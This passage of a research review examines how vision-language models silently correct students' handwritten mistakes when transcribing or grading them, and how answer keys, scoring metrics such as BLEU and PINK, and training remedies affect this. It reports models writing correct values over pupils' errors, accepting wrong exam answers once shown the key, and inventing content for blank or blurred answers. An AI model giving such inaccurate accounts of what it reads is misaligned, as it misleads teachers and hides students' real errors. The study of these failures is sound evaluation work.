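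Related work also finds that models only partly behave like an ideal reader. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four VLMs a passage and an image that supported different answers. A formula that added the evidence from the two on a log scale predicted the models' preferences well, but it needed separate weights for text and images. It did much worse when both weights were set to the values Bayes' rule requires. The study did not vary the models' built-in knowledge, which supplies the expected answer to a sum.

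In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) measured built-in knowledge using pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The eleven open models they tested were generally more likely to report the eagle when the image was clearer and the parrot when the expectation was stronger, and the two effects were additive. Together, the effects explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases. Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the balance between image and expectation was optimal.

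Blurring the pirate picture made models rely more on expectation, consistent with the first of the five predictions. But when Kawakatsu and Ishiyama made their sums look like poor scans, repairs became rarer, which is why only seven of the ten models met the criterion. Total repairs fell from 431 to 235, while the number expected by chance fell only from 42 to 31.

The difference may come from the source of the expectation. A model expects a parrot because of the question, which stays the same when the picture is blurred. It expects 333 because it has read 37 × 9, and if a poor scan hides the 7, it can't work out that answer. For sums, then, poor image quality can weaken the expectation as well as the evidence. This is an exception to the first prediction, and it means that a clean scan does not protect against repairs.

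Models sometimes make the reverse error, reporting what they see when asked for what they know. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from general knowledge while looking at an altered picture. Their accuracy fell to between 18 and 56% because they described the picture instead. Both errors seem to come from difficulty separating questions about the picture from questions about general knowledge.

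Training may make this harder when answers are judged partly on correct arithmetic. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract data from receipts. They checked, among other things, whether the items in the training data added up to the total. This is a sensible way to catch labellers' mistakes, but it could also leave a model with few examples of totals that are wrong on the page.

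### Remedies and what they cost

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested several ways to reduce repairs. They counted a remedy as successful for a model if the model no longer met the criterion and the remedy had clearly cut its ratio by at least half. They also checked whether the model transcribed true sums about as well as before, allowing a loss of up to 5 percentage points:

| Remedy | Models tested | Repairs clearly reduced | Accuracy kept | Both |
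|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to copy mistakes | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| One question for each symbol | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each symbol cropped and read alone | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on sums | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Training on sums and other mathematics | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blocked attention | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Instructing the models to transcribe exactly what was written and correct nothing reduced repairs in all ten. In Gemma-4-12B, repairs fell from 6.8% of readings to none, while accuracy dropped by one point. But Qwen3.5-4B still repaired 6.2% of false sums, down from 8.0%. Anyone using a model to transcribe pupils' work should include such an instruction, since it has almost no downside, and then test whether it works for that model.

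Reading each symbol separately prevents most repairs because it removes the arithmetic. It also removes the context that helps with unclear digits, and exact transcription of true sums fell by 24 to 85 points. Asking about one position at a time was even worse, because the models lost count of the symbols and got at most 3.6% of true sums right.

Changing a model's internal activity has had modest results in other studies. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used it to improve accuracy on oddly coloured objects by at most 3.8 points. Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the parts of the model that carry evidence from the image into the answer. This corrected 12 to 33% of the cases in which the model had given the expected answer instead of what the image showed, but on a second set of pictures it also made more correct answers wrong than they had allowed for.

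Training looks more promising than the table suggests. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama trained three models on 3,000 true and false sums, with the written symbols as the correct output. This reduced repairs but made the models 14 to 24 points worse at transcribing other mathematical expressions. Adding 3,000 ordinary expressions to the training solved that problem:

| Model | Repairs before | Repairs after | Change on true sums | Other expressions |
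|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4% | 2.0% | +5.1 points | 68% to 72% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 0.7% | +3.9 points | 68% to 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.6% | 1.6% | +7.4 points | 63% to 70% |

After this training, none of the three models met the criterion for repairs. They do not count as successes in the table of remedies because too few repairs remained to estimate the ratio precisely. Still, a model that makes at most about a third as many repairs and reads everything else better is a clear improvement in practice. This also fits the results on printed misspellings, where training on planted errors helped much more than instructions did.

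However, the training sums had mistakes only in their answers. When the wrong digit was on the left-hand side, repairs clearly fell in only one of the three models.

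## Students' written solutions with planted mistakes

A written solution usually runs over several lines, so it gives a model transcribing it more context than a single sum would. The model can infer what a number ought to be from the question at the top of the page, the line above or the line below.

The main collection of such pages is FERMAT, which Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* It contains 2,244 photographed solutions to 609 school mathematics problems. They built it in four steps:

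1. They collected problems and correct solutions for grades 7 to 12 from textbooks and competitive exams. GPT-4o converted them to LaTeX, and the researchers checked the results.
2. GPT-4o altered each correct solution in several ways, usually by planting a mistake. The researchers checked these too.
3. Forty-three people copied the altered solutions by hand on various kinds of paper and photographed them with their phones.
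4. The researchers checked that each photograph showed the intended change.

The last check matters because a copyist might absent-mindedly write the correct number in place of the planted mistake. A model that transcribed that page faithfully would then appear to have repaired the mistake itself.

| Kind of change | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | 611 | Copying 45 from the question as 54 |
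| Conceptual | 609 | Giving the area of a circle as 2πr |
| Notational | 255 | Writing × for + |
| Presentation | 429 | Giving a length in kilograms |
| Superficial | 340 | Renaming a variable, which leaves the solution correct |

The steps after a mistake affect how easily a model can silently repair it and how easily a grader can notice the repair. Suppose a solution contains 6 × 7 = 48 and then adds 5. In 108 of the FERMAT solutions, the mistake carries forward, as in 48 + 5 = 53. If a model changes the first 48 to 42, the two lines no longer match, which an attentive grader could notice. In another 80, the next steps return to the right number, as in 42 + 5 = 47. A model could then copy the 42 from the next line without doing any arithmetic, and the repaired transcript would be consistent.

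### Three tasks for a grader

Nath and colleagues tested nine VLMs on three tasks: determining whether a solution contains an error (detection), identifying the line it is on (localisation), and writing out a corrected solution (correction). The models did each task both directly from the photograph and in two stages, first transcribing the page and then looking for the error in their own transcript.

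If a model silently repairs a mistake in the first stage, there is no mistake left to find in the second. But a model can also copy a mistake faithfully and fail to recognise it, so the scores do not show how often silent repairs caused the failures. Some models did better when Nath and colleagues replaced the handwriting with print, which suggests that reading was at least part of the problem.

The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected 77% of the errors, but that figure is now out of date. *VEHME* describes a later open model, built to grade handwritten mathematics, that came close to the accuracy of commercial systems on FERMAT and another collection. FERMAT's pages are still useful because the position of every mistake is known.

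### How a repaired copy can get the better score

Researchers often score transcriptions of mathematics with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the output also occur in the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single tokens that match, *p*₂ the share of token pairs, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference.

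Take a student who writes

2*x* + 3 ≤ 11

2*x* ≤ 8

*x* ≤ 5

The last line should be *x* ≤ 4. If each number, letter and sign is one token, the solution has 13. LaTeX has two names for the ≤ sign, *le* and *leq*, which print identically. Suppose that the reference uses *leq*. One model also uses *leq* but repairs the answer, and another copies the answer faithfully but uses *le*:

| Transcript | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
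|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, with *leq* | 12/13 | 11/12 | 10/11 | 9/10 | 0.91 |
| Faithful, with *le* | 10/13 | 6/12 | 3/11 | 1/10 | 0.32 |

When printed, the faithful copy would look exactly like the student's page, but it scores about a third as high as the copy that hides the mistake.

An evaluator can avoid this particular problem by standardising the commands or by using Character Detection Matching (CDM), which Wang et al. (2025) proposed in *Image Over Text*. CDM turns both formulas into images and matches their characters, so it does not matter which command produced a sign. Either method would give the faithful copy full marks.

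The repair would still lower the score very little, as it does with CER. On a 200-token page, repairing one number in the middle lowers BLEU from 1 to about 0.987. A model that copied the mistake but misread two other symbols far apart would score lower, at about 0.975.

### Penalising over-correction

*When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (Seong, Liermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called PINK, which explicitly penalises over-correction, the paper's term for silent repair. For this score, a language model grades each transcript against a rubric.

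PINK and BLEU ranked 15 VLMs quite differently on FERMAT. PINK penalized GPT-4o heavily for often correcting the students' work and rated Gemini 2.5 Flash the most faithful. Newer models have since replaced both, so PINK's ranking is of little use for choosing a model today, but the difference between the two rankings is still a reason to be cautious about BLEU.

Any such ranking also depends on the size of the penalty, which should be much larger for transcripts that will be graded than for those that people only search.

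In Seong and colleagues' comparison of the two measures, human experts preferred PINK in 55.0% of cases and BLEU in 39.5%. The remaining 5.5% were presumably ties. Excluding those, the experts preferred PINK about 58% of the time, a fairly modest lead over a measure with such obvious faults. These preferences also do not show how many repairs PINK finds or misses.

*PA-CDM* (2026) provides some independent support for using a model as the judge. It gave a VLM the same images, transcripts and rubric as six human annotators. The VLM's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs, higher than any automatic metric in the study, and hardly changed over three repeats. But a VLM judge that looks at the page could agree closely with humans on transcripts in general and still miss repairs, because it might repair the same digit as the transcriber. Comparing the transcript with a typed reference should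 be safer, since the models that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested almost never repaired typed sums.

A count of corrected mistakes also includes ordinary misreadings that happen to produce the correct digit. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama devised the confusion null to address this problem.

### The correct value against a placebo

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama used FERMAT to try to separate accidental repairs from those caused by expectation. They kept only the solutions in which the planted mistake replaces a whole number just after an equals sign with another of the same length that differs in one or two digits. This left 232 solutions on 182 photographed pages. Ten open VLMs transcribed each solution three times, for 696 readings per model.

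The models wrote the correct value in place of the wrong one in 47 to 222 of those readings, or 7 to 32%. The same models made repairs in about 1 to 10% of readings of the cleanly drawn sums. The higher rates on the longer solutions, which offer more context, fit the prediction that repair is more likely when the context allows fewer alternatives. But the photographs also differ from the drawn sums in handwriting, layout and image quality, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of context.

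They could not use the confusion null here because it requires knowing how often a model confuses the same handwritten digits when the solution contains no mistake, and the photographs show those digits only in the false version. They had therefore planned a cruder baseline, which assumes that a misread number is equally likely to be read as any value at the same distance from the written one.

Suppose a student's page has 56 where 54 is correct. The baseline implies that a model should misread 56 as 58 about as often as 54. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested this with placebo values like 58. The baseline predicted roughly 75 placebo readings across all ten models. The models produced 3, and they wrote the correct value 1,040 times.

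Kawakatsu and Ishiyama call the planned test uninterpretable, even though the gap between 1,040 and 3 looks conclusive. The test was supposed to compare the number of repairs with the number expected by chance, but its baseline predicted 25 times too many placebo readings, so its estimate of chance repairs can't be trusted either. They report only the counts, because replacing the baseline after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of planning the test in advance.

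Their caution is procedurally right, but chance is a very poor explanation for the 1,040 readings. If misreadings almost never produce the placebo 58, they should rarely produce the correct 54 either, unless the correct digits look far more like the written ones than the placebo digits do. Ordinary resemblance is unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 300 to 1.

It is less certain that the models did any arithmetic. On some pages they may have found the correct number on another line, as in the solution that continues with 42 + 5. Blanking out the other lines of each photograph would help distinguish the two explanations.

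### Classifying errors when nobody planted them

With ordinary handwriting, an evaluator has to infer the cause from the errors themselves. *WildHandBench* attempts this with 500 documents, including medical records, letters and mathematics, and 18 models. Its method has four steps:

1. A program aligns the output with the correct text and keeps only the segments that differ.
2. A separate language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, calculates the perplexity of both versions of each segment. Perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is.
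3. If the output is less surprising than the correct text, the program classes the error as prior-driven. Text that corresponds to nothing on the page always counts as prior-driven.
4. The program divides the number of characters in prior-driven segments of the output by the number in all its wrong segments.

When people transcribed the same documents, 49% of their errors were prior-driven by this measure, compared with 63 to 79% for models with working vision components.

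A program that uses no knowledge of English and confuses *a* with *o* illustrates Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's objection about look-alike characters. When it reads "cot" as "cat", the output is probably the less surprising word, so the error counts as prior-driven, while the reverse error does not. The share of its errors counted as prior-driven would therefore be well above zero, even though it uses no expectations about the text. The exact share would depend on the symbols it confuses and the words in the documents.

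The rule for added text can raise the share further. Suppose a transcript contains 100 wrong characters, of which 40 are additions and 60 are ordinary misreadings, and half of the misreadings happen to produce more likely text. The share is then 40 + 30 = 70%, which is within the range of the real models, even though none of the errors is a repair.

Comparing people with models is more informative than the percentages alone, because both worked from the same documents under the same rules. But the comparison is not quite fair, because omitted text has a length of zero in the output and so drops out of the calculation. *WildHandBench* reports that people tended to write down only part of what they could not read, while models filled it in. Some of the gap between 49% and the models' shares may therefore reflect how people and models handle illegible handwriting, rather than how often they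 change words they could have read.

### Labels that keep the writer's mistakes

A test on real schoolwork needs reference transcripts that preserve the students' mistakes. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) contains 77,572 images of handwriting in English, Chinese and mathematical notation. About 30,500 come from more than 6,000 real mathematics answer sheets, and another 874 are Chinese compositions by students. A team of more than 50 experts labeled this new material, keeping misspellings and miscopied numbers. The other 60% of the images come from public collections and keep their original labels, which may follow different rules.

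Guo and colleagues show examples of two large models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B, writing a corrected version of what the student had written. These examples show that the problem occurs on real schoolwork, but not how often.

The labels leave out everything the student crossed out. This makes scoring easier, but an editor making a diplomatic transcription would keep each deletion and mark it. A teacher might also want to see that a student first wrote the right answer, then changed it.

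Another difficulty is that each label began as a model's draft, which one expert corrected and a second reviewed. If the draft had silently repaired a mistake, the experts had to notice. Fraser's experiments with suggested transcripts give some reason to worry about this, although her recordings were far harder to make out than most handwriting. Any repair the experts missed would make the scoring penalize models that copied the mistake and reward those that repaired it. *WildHandBench* has a similar weakness, because its annotators could consult transcripts from three models.

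FERMAT avoids this problem. Its creators knew what each page should say before anyone picked up a pen.

### Planted mistakes and pupils' own

The drawback of that certainty is that the FERMAT pages only imitate schoolwork. GPT-4o chose the details of each mistake and placed them in solutions that were otherwise correct. A pupil who does not understand fractions may get four lines wrong in related ways, which makes the right answer harder to infer from the surrounding work. A model might therefore repair fewer of these mistakes than of FERMAT's.

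The problems may also be unusually familiar to the models. Many came from widely used textbooks, so a model may have seen the correct solution during training. The tests on printed passages found that models tend to recite familiar text instead of reading it. A model would have less to recite if the problems came from a worksheet that a teacher had just written.

Other differences could make repairs more common in real work. FERMAT's copyists worked from a finished text and had no reason to hesitate. A pupil who is unsure of an answer may write a 5 over a 3 or squeeze a digit into a gap, which makes the mistake itself harder to read. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) also describes a real submission with a rotated page, for which the model reported a correct answer that was not there. It is hard to say which of these differences has the most effect,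 so FERMAT's rates may be too high or too low for a classroom.

The proportion of wrong work also differs. About 85% of FERMAT's solutions contain a real mistake, and the rest have only superficial changes. A model that repairs 10% of wrong answers would repair about 85 of every 1,000 answers at FERMAT's proportion, but only 20 of every 1,000 in a class that gets a fifth of its answers wrong.

Tests on students' own work suggest that VLMs are particularly weak at handling mistakes. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models questions about real students' handwritten and hand-drawn answers in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, and found that the models had the most trouble with student errors. Song et al. (2026) tested 16 models on authentic scratchwork and found that they fell well short of human experts, especially in visual recognition and logical reasoning. Neither result shows how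 often models silently repair errors, because a model can read an error correctly and still misjudge it or explain it badly.

One mistake from a real college quiz does show a repair directly. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student finding the limit of (*x*² − *x* − 6) / |*x* − 3| as *x* approaches 3 from above. The numerator is (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2), so the fraction equals *x* + 2 when *x* is greater than 3. The limit is therefore 3 + 2 = 5, but the student wrote 3 + 2 = 6.

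GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the page three times and corrected the sum on the third. When Yu and colleagues told it not to correct any errors, it left the sum uncorrected in several more runs, though they do not say how many. If the true rate of correction was one in three, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no corrections in three more runs, even without the instruction.

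## Grading exams with the answer key in view

Graders usually work with an answer key, which gives the correct or reference solution. The key can help them read untidy work. If a digit could be a 4 or a 9 and the key has 4, the grader has a good reason to read it as a 4. But knowing the expected answer can also make a grader see a 4 where the student wrote a 9.

A grader can award an undeserved mark by misreading a mistake as the correct answer, or by reading the mistake correctly and excusing it. Only the misreading is a silent repair. The evidence suggests that seeing the answer key makes models more likely to misread mistakes in this way, but stricter in judging what they read.

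### Sixty-one exams, with and without the key

*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, 2026) nearly isolates the reading step. Students at a German university solved problems on paper, then entered each result as a single capital letter in a printed table. Comparing a letter with the key takes no judgement, so a wrong mark almost always means the model misread the letter. The test covered 61 exams with 3,141 answers.

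Grabowski's earlier system, a program trained to find and classify letters, had reached 88% accuracy on such tables. A similar program got 91% on these exams, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 97.6% without seeing an answer key. Many of the letters that only Gemini read correctly were cursive, were written above their cell, or shared a cell with a crossed-out answer.

Five VLMs read every exam in two modes. In plain mode, a model received the page image and was told to report the letter in each column. In "weak-hint" mode, it also received the correct letters for that page. Grabowski does not print the full prompts but quotes the hint as "the expected letters are ...". A model could take "expected" to mean the letters it should find on the page.

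A false negative is a correct answer marked wrong, and a false positive is a wrong answer marked correct. Grabowski's error rates imply that about 2,395 of the answers were correct and 746 were wrong. The models made the following errors:

| Model | False negatives, no key | False negatives, key | False positives, no key | False positives, key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
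| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 137 | 37 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 | 27 | 5 | 80 |
| Grok-4.3 | 239 | 39 | 1 | 193 |

With the answer key, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose to 98.4%. It rejected 0.58% of correct answers, down from 2.17%, and accepted 1.5% of wrong ones, up from 0.1%. Grok accepted 26% of the wrong answers, although its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 89.6% to 90.1%.

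Both modes used the same images, so the answer key almost certainly made the models accept more wrong answers. The plain mode also shows how rarely a misread letter happens to match the correct answer. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama needed the confusion null to estimate this for sums.

Some of this generosity is reasonable. About 76% of the answers were correct, so before looking at the handwriting, an ideal reader would favour the key's letter over any particular wrong letter by 0.76 / (0.24 / 25), or about 79 to 1. It would therefore read many ambiguous letters as matching the key.

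But ambiguous letters cannot explain most of Grok's false positives. Its accuracy in plain mode implies that it misread only about 90 of the 746 wrong letters. At least 100 of the 193 wrong letters it accepted with the key must therefore have been ones it had read correctly without the key.

Human graders, presumably with the key at hand, assigned the official marks that Grabowski used as the truth. If a marker generously read a doubtful letter as the correct one, a model that read it differently would get a false negative. The plain mode may therefore be a little better than it looks.

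### Mistakes that students will not report

Grabowski converted the scores into grades using one sample grading scale. Without the key, Flash-Lite graded 12 of the 61 exams too low and none too high. With the key, it graded three too low and four too high.

Grabowski recommends using the key because false negatives take away marks students have earned, whereas false positives at worst make the grading lenient. Students would receive their results by email and be asked to respond only if their grade would get worse. The three students with unfairly low grades could then complain.

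If every student with an unfairly low grade complained and staff corrected the grade, staff would review 12 exams without the key, and every grade would end up right. With the key, they would review three, and four grades would stay too high. Avoiding nine reviews doesn't seem worth leaving four undeserved grades on an exam that certifies what someone can do.

A larger invented example shows how the balance depends on the class. Suppose that 1,000 answers include 200 wrong ones. Without a key, the grader rejects 4% of the correct answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. A key halves the false rejections and doubles the false acceptances. Students report every mark they unfairly lost and no mark they unfairly gained. The table also gives the results for a weaker class with 600 wrong answers:

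| Class and method | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors | Errors left after complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong, no key | 32 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| 200 wrong, key | 16 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| 600 wrong, no key | 16 | 12 | 28 | 12 |
| 600 wrong, key | 8 | 24 | 32 | 24 |

In the first class, the key removes a third of the errors but doubles the number that nobody reports. In the weaker class, it also increases the total number of errors. With real models, error rates can change more sharply than this. At the rates Grabowski measured for GPT-5.2, a key would cut the false rejections in the first class from 48 to 9 and raise the false acceptances from 1 to 21.

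Grabowski considered running both modes and having a person check the answers where they differ, but judged this unnecessary because false positives were rare and favoured the student. For Flash-Lite, the change in the error counts implies at least 48 such answers, or a little under one per exam. Even if the true number is a few times higher, a person would have to check only a few letters on each exam, which seems worth doing to catch most of the marks wrongly awarded because the model saw the key.

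### What a key does to judgement

Typed answers remove the problem of reading handwriting. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 typed answers to school and textbook physics questions. An older AI model had written the answers, and three people had marked them. The models marked each answer without a key, with the correct key, and with a false key that contained a deliberate change, such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large.

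The models' average marks differed from the human graders' marks by 12.7% of the available marks without a key, 8.3% with the correct key and 31.6% with the false one. With the false key, the models often gave almost no marks to answers that deserved full marks.

Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the key instead of checking the physics. But the instructions told the models to compare each answer with the supplied solution and to be strict, so some of this deference was following instructions. The models still ranked the answers fairly well, which suggests they were judging them to some extent. The false key mainly made models reject correct answers, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a correct key makes them excuse mistakes.

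Other evidence suggests that models excuse fewer mistakes when they have a correct key. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a model grading typed proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme gave the weakest ones 1.7 points too many on average. The excess was larger when the model could not fully solve the problem itself.

Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with handwriting in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested a system on a Slovenian electronics quiz. The questions asked for explanations, formulas and a circuit diagram. GPT-5.2's grades were on average 0.2 points out of 100 above the lecturer's when it had a text summary of the lecturer's solution, and 6.4 points above when it didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap grew from 0.3 to 8.0 points without the summary.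 This was one quiz in a class of about 15, graded by one lecturer, but the change was consistent over three runs of each model.

These results are compatible with Grabowski's. Someone grading an explanation of voltage dividers has to decide how much explanation is enough, and a reference solution sets that standard. Grabowski's exams required no such judgement, so the key could affect only how the answers were read. Perš and colleagues compared only the final grades, so their key may also have caused some misreadings that the stricter judgement outweighed.

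Perš and colleagues had also noticed during development that a model occasionally invented content for a blank answer, so they added a step that checks which questions have an answer before grading starts.

In simple arithmetic, a model can work out the answer key without being given it. Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Big Picture*, asked four models to report and grade the final answers in 288 pieces of work by Ghanaian middle-school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 89% of the answers correctly but graded 95% correctly, while Claude 3.7 reported 76% correctly and graded 84% correctly. Henkel and colleagues suggest that these models used the mathematics to make up for poor reading.

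A simpler explanation is that about half the students' answers were wrong, and a wrong answer misread as another wrong answer still gets the right grade. If Gemini misread correct and wrong answers equally often, about half of the 11% it misread would still have received the right grade, and it would have graded about 94.5% of answers correctly without any help from context. The results also do not show whether the models mainly accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones, because Henkel and colleagues' text and table contradict each other on this.

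### From reading errors to grades

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* separates reading errors from judging errors in real university work. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash graded 600 photographed solutions to five questions from courses in numerical methods and dynamics. Each model transcribed and graded each solution in a single reply. The prompt contained the problem and the instructor's rubric of separately marked points, and could include a reference solution. Course instructors marked the same work, for a total of about 3,900 rubric decisions. When a model disagreed with the instructors, the researchers read its output to see whether it had mistranscribed the work or misapplied the rubric.

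Gemini-3-flash was the most accurate, agreeing with the instructors on 95% of rubric items. The researchers attribute 87% of its errors to transcription. That figure is close to a simple average over the five questions, three of which produced very few errors. Weighting each question by its number of errors lowers the share to about 75%, so more of the errors came from judgement than the 87% figure implies.

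Gemini's errors favoured the student by 2.5 to 1, while those of the two GPT models were about evenly split. The GPT models also made more errors of judgement. On one question, the rubric accepted a vector or its negative, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected a valid negative even after transcribing it correctly.

The models sometimes invented text that resembled the reference solution, mostly when a photograph was blurred or rotated. We would expect this if the answer key influenced their reading. But the researchers did not test the models without a key, and a model that can solve the problem could have produced the same text without one.

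In Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, one model transcribed the page and another graded the transcript. The collection has 1,334 homework solutions by 29 students in a course on electrical circuits. Experts checked transcripts of 513 of them against the pages, so Sun and colleagues could count the errors in each model's transcripts and trace which ones changed the grading. GPT-5.1 graded all the transcripts, using a reference solution and a rubric:

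| Transcriber | Solutions with an error | Errors per solution | Errors that affected grading | Exact agreement with experts on deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | – | – | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6% | 0.61 | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 1.23 | 14.7% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 2.05 | 17.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4% | 2.79 | 19.6% | 56.9% |

Multiplying the errors per solution by the share that affected grading gives about 5 harmful errors per 100 solutions for Gemini 3 Pro and 55 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Many of the other errors were in parts of the solution the rubric did not cover. An accurate grade is therefore weak evidence that the model read the whole page correctly, and a tutor that gives feedback on every step would expose more errors.

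Even with the experts' transcripts, GPT-5.1 matched the expert deductions for only about three quarters of the solutions. A graduate teaching assistant who graded the pages directly matched them for 81%. So with the best transcriber, reading errors hardly mattered, and most of the disagreement was about judgement.

Most of the reading errors that affected grades lowered students' marks, unlike Gemini's errors on the university mathematics. Ordinary misreadings should have this effect in a class where about 72% of solutions are correct, because a random change to correct work usually makes it wrong. In the mathematics study, the model had the grading material in view while it read, which may have made its errors more likely to raise marks. But the courses, models and photographs also differed.

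Sun and colleagues then tried to catch the errors in the other 821 solutions. They summarised the mistakes that transcribers had made in the first set and gave GPT-5.1 the list, so that it could look for similar ones. If it was unsure about a suspected error, a teaching assistant graded the solution. Otherwise GPT-5.1 graded it again with a report of the suspected errors. The results were as follows:

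| Transcriber | Exact agreement before | Exact agreement after | Regraded by GPT-5.1 | Regraded by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 20.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.9% | 75.8% | 25.1% | 4.4% |

Gemini's gain was about 37 solutions, and the teaching assistant graded 27, so human grading may account for much of it. GPT-5.1's gain was about 73 solutions, twice the number a person graded, so the automatic regrading must have helped too.

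However, the system regraded only solutions that had lost marks. If a transcriber had repaired a student's only mistake, the solution would have received full marks and nobody would have looked at it again. Grabowski's system has the same gap, because it relies on students to complain.

### Which students it affects

Undeserved marks go mostly to students who make many mistakes. If GPT-5.2 graded an exam of 50 one-mark questions with the key in view and made errors at the rates in Grabowski's study, a student with 5 wrong answers would unfairly gain about half a mark and lose about half a mark. A student with 30 wrong answers would gain about three marks and lose a quarter of one. The extra marks make the weaker student seem to need less help.

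Lucy and colleagues asked 11 models questions about what pupils had written or drawn, such as how many squares a drawing contained. They gave the models the mathematics problem but no answer key. All 11 described correct work more accurately than incorrect work, by 6 to 10 percentage points when the researchers compared answers to the same problem.

Pupils who make mistakes might also write less neatly, so one of the researchers redrew 336 answers by hand on a digital canvas to see whether neatness mattered. The four models tested on the redrawn answers were generally more accurate than before, but they still did 4 to 10 points worse on incorrect work, so untidiness explains little of the gap.

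When these four models wrongly described an incorrect answer, their description matched the typical correct answer 29 to 35% of the time. In one case, a pupil had drawn 12 squares to represent cups of red paint and a model reported 9, the number in the correct solution. The models seem to have been influenced by an answer key they worked out themselves. But there was no estimate of how often such matches would occur by chance, and some questions made them more likely, such as one that asked how many dots were in a pupil's array when the pupil had not drawn one.

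The models also had trouble judging pupils' mistakes when they were given a teacher's description of the drawing. The description improved their answers, but they still did worse than on other kinds of question without a description. Some models tended to miss mistakes and others reported mistakes that were not there, so these errors do not consistently favour the pupil.

Henkel and colleagues had models grade 150 drawings from the same collection, with and without a description of each drawing. They measured agreement with teachers by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.38 from the image alone and between 0.43 and 0.47 with a description. Two teachers grading independently reached only 0.45. Much of the models' difficulty with these drawings was in reading them, and the remaining disagreement was hard to distinguish from ordinary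 disagreement between teachers.

### Human markers and the rules for exams

Human markers also use answer keys and can make the same mistake. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exams regulator, lists matching and scanning among markers' strategies, along with closer scrutiny and evaluation. A marker scanning a page for an expected number is probably more likely to see it when it isn't there. In the university mathematics study, staff could often finish grading a blurred page by inferring the missing parts, though the researchers warn that this can go wrong.

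Markers who share an answer key can still disagree. The three markers in the study by Yeadon and colleagues had the question and the reference answer, and they all agreed on 77% of the typed answers, most of which were worth only one or two marks. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had two lecturers regrade 291 parts of handwritten university answers. Agreement among the lecturers and the original examiner averaged 0.55 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. A model reached 0.73 with the examiner, but it had learned from that examiner's marks on other answers.

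Neither study had people mark the same handwriting with and without a key, so neither measured how often a key makes a human marker misread a mistake. Fraser's experiments with suggested transcripts give some reason to expect that this happens. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether models are worse than people at this. Grok's rate of 26% on single capital letters would be surprising in a careful human marker.

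Ofqual, the regulator in England, does not allow AI alone to decide a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates. Williamson explains that Ofqual's rules require human judgement, and that it is also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. The rule applies to both typed and handwritten answers. Ofqual is more favourable to using AI to check human marking. Yeadon and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

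Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough. People might mark every answer a second time, mark only a sample, or monitor the statistics. Monitoring would probably not reveal a few undeserved marks per exam. A second marker could catch them, but only by reading the student's page instead of a transcript.

Appeals, like Grabowski's emails, are a weak safeguard because few students will challenge a mark that is too high. They may not work well for low marks either. The head of Ofqual told members of Parliament that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

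## How to test a reader or grader for silent repair

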